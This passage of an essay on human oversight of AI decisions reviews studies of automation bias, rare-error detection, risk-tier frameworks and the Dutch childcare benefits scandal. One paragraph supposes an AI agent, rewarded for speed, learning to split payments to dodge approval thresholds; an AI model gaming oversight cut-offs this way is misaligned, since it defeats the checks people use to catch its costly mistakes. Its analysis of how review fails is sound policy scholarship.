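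In the last step the system was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. They were right a little more than half the time, even though the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. They caught errors much more often than the software testers did.

The results from the start of the trial are less favorable to human review. The physicians scored about 81%, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every answer from the 90% reliable system. They must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In the invoice example, a clerk with that record wouldn't be worth paying, whatever the stakes.

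Just 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned the system's decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers put the question to them. Disagreeing with one answer is evidently easier than concluding that the system is failing, partly because a doctor sees few cases and often doesn't learn the right answer. A hospital that compared the system's answers with confirmed diagnoses could detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% within a few dozen cases. The researchers also suggest that the organisation should monitor the system.

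The trial tested a popular remedy, cognitive forcing, in which reviewers form their own view before seeing the machine's answer. It didn't help, and in the final step physicians who had done this scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had few physicians, so some of that gap may be due to chance. Perhaps forming an opinion first protects people only when they are confident enough to stick to it.

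This was a laboratory test of one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The system also failed more abruptly than most real systems do, which makes the result more worrying, because an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a slow one.

### Recruiters, lenders and a biased adviser

Reviewers may also fail to correct discrimination, even after a warning. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people add numbers under a time limit and decide how much of a loan to pay back, then trained models to predict who would do well.

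Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. The researchers assigned them to one of three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

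The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. Professionals using the generic model favoured men over women.

Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, so simple automation bias does not explain the results. Participants often overruled the models, but partly to suit their own preferences rather than to correct unfair advice. An employer who saw only the number of overrides might have concluded that oversight was working well.

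One weakness of the experiment is that it paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed. Most would have earned more by following either model, so rejecting the generic model's advice out of fairness would usually have meant earning less. Real employers may create similar pressure, though. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

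The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is uncomfortable for the Commission because the AI Act relies on human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with racially biased recommendations from an AI. The participants' choices reflected the AI's bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had nothing in the applications to weigh against the recommendations.

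### Who is better at the task

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect in standard deviations so they could compare, for example, the accuracy of doctors with that of students.

| How people working with AI compared with | Average effect |
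|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, the people or the AI | −0.23 |
| People alone, in tasks where they beat the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, in tasks where it beat the people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which an AI alone was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

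This is a problem for the higher tiers because a regulator should admit only well-performing systems to high-stakes work, so the required reviewer will often be worse at the task than the machine. AI has improved greatly since the experiments ended in 2023, so that is probably true of many more tasks today.

These findings don't justify removing the reviewer, because the studies mostly measured average performance, which counts all errors equally. A doctor who introduces ten trivial errors but prevents one death lowers the accuracy score and is still well worth having. The studies also varied widely, and the average loss was small.

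Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This may matter to the FDA, because American law exempts some medical software from review partly on the assumption that clinicians will use its explanations to check it.

Later work on diagnosis is more encouraging. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two make different kinds of error that cancel out. However, these groups pooled separate diagnoses, whereas a doctor asked to approve a machine's diagnosis has seen it and is no longer an independent source. Even a doctor who forms an opinion first, as in the heart-sound trial, can abandon it after seeing the machine's answer. A fixed rule for combining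 the two answers would keep both.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

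Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

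The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the clinic's patients appeared to be real, which should have made the radiologists more careful there.

The low-prevalence effect is partly sensible. A faint shadow on a scan is more likely to be cancer if half of the scans show cancer than if one in 300 does, so it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence when cancer is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them, but no worse at telling them from other things. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate.

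When errors are rare, reviewers are habitually reluctant to report doubtful cases. In a high tier they should still report them, because a miss may cause a death, while a false alarm may take only ten extra minutes of somebody's time. Reluctance would make sense if the two mistakes were equally bad.

Very rare targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

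Suppose reviewers of an AI system's decisions had catch rates like these. The first two rows use Wolfe's results, including the 16% of targets that participants missed at 10% prevalence, and the last row uses results from the game.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Catch rate | Errors per 10,000 decisions | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 1,000 | 840 | 160 |
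| 1% | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 10 | 2.7 | 7.3 |

The best system still does the least harm, but reducing a system's error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes reviewers far less useful, because they stop about 3 errors instead of 70. By the invoice rule, the stakes must be about 26 times as high to justify the same check. A high-tier system that has passed strict tests is likely to be near the bottom of the table, where the law most often requires human review.

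These figures are only illustrative, because they come from different tasks, and reading a loan decision isn't much like searching an X-ray. A second reason to expect people to review better systems less well is that, as Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, overseers have a stronger incentive to let AI decide as it improves. The paper concludes that people and AI may get the best results together when the AI is of lower quality, depending on the people. That would be hard to recommend to a hospital, but the incentive is real, since nearly every check of a highly accurate system finds no error and feels like a waste of time.

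### False assurance, blame and lost skill

Weak review can do more harm than no review if other people rely on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He argued that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer doubts about a system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Consistent with this argument, Utah defended Doctronic's prescribing pilot by relying on physician approvals that the state planned to phase out.

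Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before adopting it. The decision would then be open to democratic review. This is a sound demand, but the existing process deserves the same scrutiny. The European professionals who worked without AI were biased too, and rejecting an imperfect system may leave decisions to officials whose errors nobody has measured.

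The person in the loop can also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology by taking the blame for its failures. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots were easy to blame, even though years of automated flight had given them little practice at the task they suddenly faced.

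Someone should be held responsible for a bad decision, and it is fair to choose a reviewer who had the time, information and power to stop it. A recruiter who has to clear 2,000 applications by Friday doesn't have that time and shouldn't be held responsible, even though their name will be on the rejections.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the point about practice to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", in roughly these steps:

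1. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests.
2. The user does less of the work personally and gradually loses the skill needed to judge it.
3. The agent seldom needs help, so the user stops following what it is doing and is badly prepared for the rare case that matters.
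4. If developers train later models on users' approvals, careless approvals reward confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of review worse.

The first three steps build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", which is that automation leaves people with the hardest interventions and the least practice. The evidence about agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is far from showing that those people would miss an agent's mistakes. The training loop is a warning about what could happen rather than a finding.

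Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. I would add that people could adapt by approving everything by reflex.

### When review works

Human oversight has had clear successes. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions people who took over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations, British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and the many users who spot chatbots' factual errors. But the writers also ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

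In the successful cases, the overseer probably had information the machine lacked. A driver can see the road, and a social worker may have met the family. Such independent information is the condition for effective review that is most often missing, and an explanation from the machine doesn't supply it.

How well reviewers catch errors also depends on their time and authority. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks and regular practice without AI. They would also not give the reviewer's job to anyone who benefits from an approval, and would remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines, so a formal power to overrule the machine may go unused unless the employer makes it safe to use.

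An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airport software adds false images of guns and explosives to the X-rays of travellers' bags. Screeners who find one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain.

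Measuring a catch rate with planted errors takes few cases. The radiologists in Evans's study found 35 of 50 planted cancers, which is enough to put their true catch rate at roughly 56% to 81%. Approving the invoice software, by contrast, would have required about 75,000 error-free payments. The planted errors must resemble real ones, though, and someone has to make sure that a fake loan refusal or a fake target is never acted on.

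Planted cases may also make reviewers more alert, but the evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials, and found that adding planted targets helped them find the real ones. One trial in six was planted, which would be a heavy burden for a radiologist. In a later experiment, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

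Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right strengthens the low-prevalence effect, probably because it keeps reminding them that there was usually nothing to find.

Organisations should also record how often reviewers overrule the AI, how long they take and, above all, whether they are right. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adjust their behaviour to any measure their employer rewards. For example, a clerk required to overrule 5% of payment decisions will overrule that many, whether or not that many are wrong.

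If the tests show that reviewers catch few errors, regulators could rely on them less. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who wants the FDA to have medical AI tested with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check random samples once it is on the market. The maker would then have to show that the software is safe without a doctor to catch its mistakes. Spot checks would suit a screening programme that can call patients back a week later, but they would come too late for a patient whose stroke the software had missed.

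## Criticisms of sorting decisions into tiers

Planting errors can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, but not whether a framework sent them the right decisions to review. That depends on the framework's tiers, which critics have faulted for several reasons.

### Coarse categories can rank risks wrongly

A common way to set tiers is a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix's ranking matches an underlying numerical one only under certain conditions, though many people assume that it does. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his result.

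Suppose a framework scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. A risk is high if both scores are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Tier | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |
| B | 0.49 | 1.0 | Medium | 0.49 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.24 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.51 | Medium | 0.005 |

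B has nearly twice the expected loss of A but gets less oversight. C is in the lowest tier, although its expected loss is about 47 times that of D. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of the same problem with two fuel leaks under an American military safety standard.

Such reversals can be rare. If probability and severity are independent and evenly spread, a medium risk has a greater expected loss than a high one in only about 2% of pairs. But Cox found that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are less likely than mild ones. If the two scores always add up to 0.75, for example, the expected loss of every low-tier risk is above 0.125 and that of every medium-tier risk is below it, so the ranking is exactly backwards. Severe errors are often rarer than trivial ones, so this problem could easily arise in practice.

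Adding more tiers helps, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters. Any box in the grid that includes probabilities close to zero includes risks with an expected loss close to zero. If a framework puts that box in its top tier, some risks rated high may be no worse than some rated low. If it doesn't, an unlikely catastrophe never reaches the top tier.

The best defence of tiers is that organisations often lack the numbers for the invoice formula. This is a good reason to start with rough categories, but not to keep using them once an organisation has measured its error rate and knows what errors cost.

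### Gaming the cut-offs

A cut-off gives people a reason to stay just below it. If payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval, an employee can split a $36,000 invoice into four payments of $9,000. An AI agent that developers reward for finishing tasks quickly might learn to do the same. Under the AI Act, a maker may be tempted to say its product performs only a preparatory task so that it qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption.

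Staying below a cut-off can be legitimate. A company that limits its agent to payments of up to $9,900 also limits what a single mistake can cost. It is a problem when a decision moves to a lower tier without becoming less dangerous, as with the split invoice. Adding together all payments to the same supplier within a month would prevent that.

Another problem is that adding up scores, as Canada's questionnaire does, can place an irreversible decision in the lowest level if the system scores low enough on less important questions. One remedy is a minimum tier. Any system with the maximum score for both severity and irreversibility would need a human to make the decision, whatever its other answers. Requiring both scores avoids human review of actions that are irreversible but minor, such as sending an embarrassing email. The AI Act similarly bars systems that profile people from using its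 exemption from the high-risk category. A veto goes further and forbids the use altogether, as the Red Cross proposes for autonomous weapons that target people.

Makers could still understate the two decisive answers, but an auditor can examine two answers much more closely than several dozen. The larger drawback is that a minimum tier gives reviewers more work. If it doubles their cases, they have half as much time for each, so it should cover only a few kinds of harm.

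### Small harms that add up

Grading each decision separately can hide the total damage. Suppose billing software processes 100 million charges a year and overcharges customers by $4 on 1% of them, for a total of $4 million. Another system makes one mistake a year, which causes a family to lose its $400,000 home. The billing errors do ten times as much financial damage, yet each one belongs in the lowest tier.

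Checking every charge would still waste money, because by the invoice rule, a $2 check that catches half of the errors would prevent an average loss of 2 cents. But reviewers could check 500 random charges for $1,000. Even with the same catch rate, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one overcharge, and engineers could then fix the software for everyone. A framework should therefore grade the billing system as well as the individual charge, because the system needs regular review even though each charge belongs in the lowest tier.

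Some philosophers would object to adding up the losses like this. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician in severe pain whom colleagues can rescue only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. He argues that they should interrupt it, however many viewers would miss the match. By similar reasoning, the family's home matters more than any number of $4 overcharges. That would affect which problem to tackle first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the overcharges when finding them costs so little.

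Losses can also build up on one person, and a series of correctable decisions can then do permanent harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Until 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare allowance. An official filling in a form like Canada's might well have called these decisions reversible, because the law let parents object and go to court, and the government could return the money if they won.

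The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the system worked after a fraud case in 2013 led to stricter checks:

1. A self-learning model selected suspicious applications, using several dozen indicators. One was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory.
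2. Officials checked the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents.
3. If they found an error, such as a missing signature, the office could reclaim the allowance for the whole year.
4. If the office suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments.
5. If parents couldn't pay, the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

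The office also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare provider, and sometimes stopped all their allowances before looking at individual cases.

Human review did little to protect parents from the model's mistakes. Officials had no information about why the system had given someone a high risk score, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The benefits department also had a financial reason to find errors, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

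The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they often faced the largest debts. A €30,000 debt repaid in 24 instalments came to €1,250 a month. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to pay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that other parents lost their homes or saw their marriages break up.

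Counts of the children removed from affected families range from over 1,600 to 3,104. Some might have gone into care anyway, but a special committee concluded that the scandal played a crucial role, according to Dutch News' *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025). The committee spoke to 35 children and 61 parents, all volunteers, so their accounts can't show how many removals the debts caused, but they do help explain how the removals happened. In Leiden University's *Public Administration student Benito investigated benefits scandal* (2025), a committee member describes how debt led to stress, lost jobs and arguments between partners.

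The head of the tax office at the time testified that people should have been able to get wrong decisions corrected. The 2020 inquiry found this almost impossible in practice. The office explained its decisions poorly, took far too long over objections and did not have them reviewed by someone independent of the first assessor. The country's highest administrative court upheld full repayment until October 2019, although the government's lawyer had advised ten years earlier that smaller repayments were possible.

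A decision is usefully reversible only if people can correct it before it does permanent harm. If a family can manage without the money for three months but an objection takes a year to resolve, the framework should treat the decision as irreversible. Pausing debt collection during an objection would have given parents more time. But in the summer of 2019, the responsible minister agreed to let forced collection continue, and stopped it in November only because parliament insisted.

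The 2020 inquiry concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked at fraud policy more widely and found that the patterns behind the scandal persisted. It recommended easier access to legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government.

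The scandal is stronger evidence about reversibility than about AI, because people chose the repayment rules and ordered the group investigations, and the 2020 inquiry did not examine the risk profiles. Defenders of tiers can also point out that the AI Act now lists systems as high-risk if authorities use them to grant or reclaim public benefits. But classifying the software could still miss the worst danger, which came from repayment rules that turned small errors into ruinous debts.

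Compensation has not undone the damage and has probably created new errors. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of them were not real victims, according to people closely involved. At €30,000 or more each, those payments would total at least €600 million. The finance ministry responded that it couldn't establish the number without reassessing every file. It had believed parents who said they never received a warning letter, because it assumed its own records were incomplete.

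Real victims are still waiting. The foundation that handles most claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to help meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government plans to apologise in January to the children taken from their homes, and to begin reviewing a limited number of their files, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026).

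On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected mother's children. *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, published by Blik op nieuws, reports that the office had reclaimed or withheld large sums for eight years, partly by deducting them from her other benefits. The court described a "snowball effect" and found that the state could have foreseen the family's financial distress. It stressed that the case was exceptional and did not establish liability to every affected child. If officials could foresee such harm, they could also have counted it when judging the stakes.

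### Systems without a single purpose

An AI agent that does many tasks is harder to sort into a tier than the Dutch model, which did only one. An office agent might format invoices on Monday and rank job applicants on Tuesday, and only the ranking is a high-risk use under the AI Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries when they go into use and fairly stable risks afterwards, but neither assumption fits agents well.

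One example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. In Anthropic's own offices, an improved version did much better than the first. At the Wall Street Journal, the same improved system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The purpose was the same in both places, so sorting by purpose would have put both shops in the same tier despite their different results.

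Makers also have some control over what counts as the purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it is legally unsettled whether a maker can avoid the high-risk category just by describing its agent's purpose differently. The European Commission's draft guidelines would make this harder by counting a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those uses were still foreseeable.

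This closes a loophole but may leave small employers in a difficult position. An employer that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the maker's legal duties. The original maker must normally help by providing technical documents and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A ten-person company that used its office agent to rank applicants could therefore have to meet these duties without any help from the maker.

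Agents also make it harder to define an error. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Often there is no single correct decision. People then can't agree on which decisions the reviewer should have stopped, so the reviewer's catch rate has no clear meaning.

An alternative to grading an agent by its intended purpose is to grade its actions, as permission systems for coding agents are meant to do. Ranking applicants would then trigger human review even if the maker sold the agent for managing calendars. But software can recognise a payment more easily than an unfair ranking, and a maker can't predict every task users will give an agent. Grading by intended purpose works well for a narrow product such as a CV scanner, because the maker can find out its own duties before selling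 the product. For general-purpose agents, it needs to be combined with checks on individual actions.

### Whether rights belong on a risk scale

Other critics object to treating violations of rights as risks at all. The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* in 2023 that this choice affects which problems regulation addresses. Risk regulation tends to focus on harm across a whole population and on making a technology acceptable. It focuses less on whether anyone should use the technology and on what is owed to the individuals it harms.

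In a related criticism of the first draft of the AI Act, Karen Yeung, Nathalie Smuha and colleagues argued in 2021 that fundamental rights have a special legal status, so anyone who interferes with them must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. A company does not show this by judging that the remaining risk is low enough.

In the Dutch group investigations, officials assumed, with no figures to support it, that 80% of the parents in a group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. On a risk scale, someone could try to justify this by comparing the fraud prevented with the harm to innocent families. On the rights view, every parent was entitled to an individual assessment, however much money the state saved by skipping it.

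This objection is a convincing argument for minimum protections, but those protections can't replace tiers entirely. Courts weigh most rights against other interests, and an agency with ten reviewers and 10,000 files has to decide which files to read first. The law can combine protections with tiers, as in the EU, where the GDPR's protections can apply to an automated decision whatever its category under the AI Act. But the Dutch parents also had a right to object, and it was worth little because the office answered too late.

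Defenders of tiers value their predictability and low cost. A company can look up its duties before it writes any code, and a small regulator can check a list without studying every product in depth. Two companies that sell the same product should also get the same treatment. These advantages are real, but when the appliedAI Institute tried to apply the AI Act's categories, it found them less predictable than the Act's supporters might hope.

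### Assessing scenarios

Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a more detailed method in *AI Risk Assessment* in 2024. They would judge AI systems in specific, realistic scenarios instead of relying on broad areas of use. The method borrows four factors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Applied to the Dutch case, it might look like this:

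| Factor | Question | Childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could go wrong? | The model flags an honest parent, and an official reclaims a year's allowance over a small mistake |
| Exposure | Whom could it affect? | Parents who receive the allowance |
| Vulnerability | Who would suffer most? | Parents on low incomes, who receive the most and have little to repay it with |
| Response | What would reduce the harm or make it worse? | Slow objections and refused repayment plans make it worse |

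The assessor then applies a proportionality test, which weighs the benefits of using the system against the rights and other values it threatens. This test includes some of what the rights critics want. The response factor also covers how long a correction takes and what happens to the family in the meantime, which a tick-box answer of "reversible" would have hidden.

Assessing scenarios takes more work than looking up a category, and two honest assessors could reach different answers. A company assessing its own product could also choose mild scenarios. Novelli and colleagues intend the method to help apply the AI Act, so regulators wouldn't have to choose between scenarios and tiers. They could use the existing categories for most systems and require scenarios for those near a boundary or those whose errors take a long time to correct.

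A good assessment would still need someone with the power and willingness to act on it. In August 2013, officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who hadn't known they were breaking the rules. The tax office kept demanding full repayment for another six years.
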